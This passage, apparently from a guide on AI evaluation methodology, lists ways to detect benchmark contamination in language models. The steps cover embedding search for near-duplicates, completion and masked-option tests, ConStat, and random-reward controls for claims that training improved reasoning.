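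2. Retrieve the nearest training items for each test item with a multilingual embedding model, and have a judge compare them. Check well beyond the closest match, and have someone read a sample of the pairs that the judge accepted and rejected. The search still misses duplicates that the embedding model ranks too low, as well as anything in a base model's private pretraining data.

3. If a model wrote the benchmark, search older benchmarks and public training data for versions of its questions before releasing it. A question may still resemble something in a solver's private data. Even careful human authors repeat themselves, and the MATH training and test sets both ask how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

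4. Without access to the training data, give the model the beginning of each test item and see whether it completes the rest. Compare the result with items published after the model's release. A model that trained on rephrased items will usually pass this test, and further training can hide what a model remembers. Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8% of MATH-500 problems after post-training, compared with 32.0% for its base version. A related test hides one of the answer options and asks the model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar combined this with a missing-word test and flagged 72.5% of MMLU questions, but a model can often work out a missing option or word without having seen the question.

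5. Run ConStat with rephrased questions, then new ones, then a different benchmark. Use questions from at least two unrelated generators, and don't rely on any generator's result on its own questions. The test misses contamination that the reference models share, and differences in format can look like contamination.

6. To support a claim that training improved reasoning, repeat the run with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. Test all the resulting models on problems published after the base model's release, and try a second model family. Recent exams are often too short to reveal a small difference, so a gain that disappears on 30 new problems may have been real, and one that survives may be luck.
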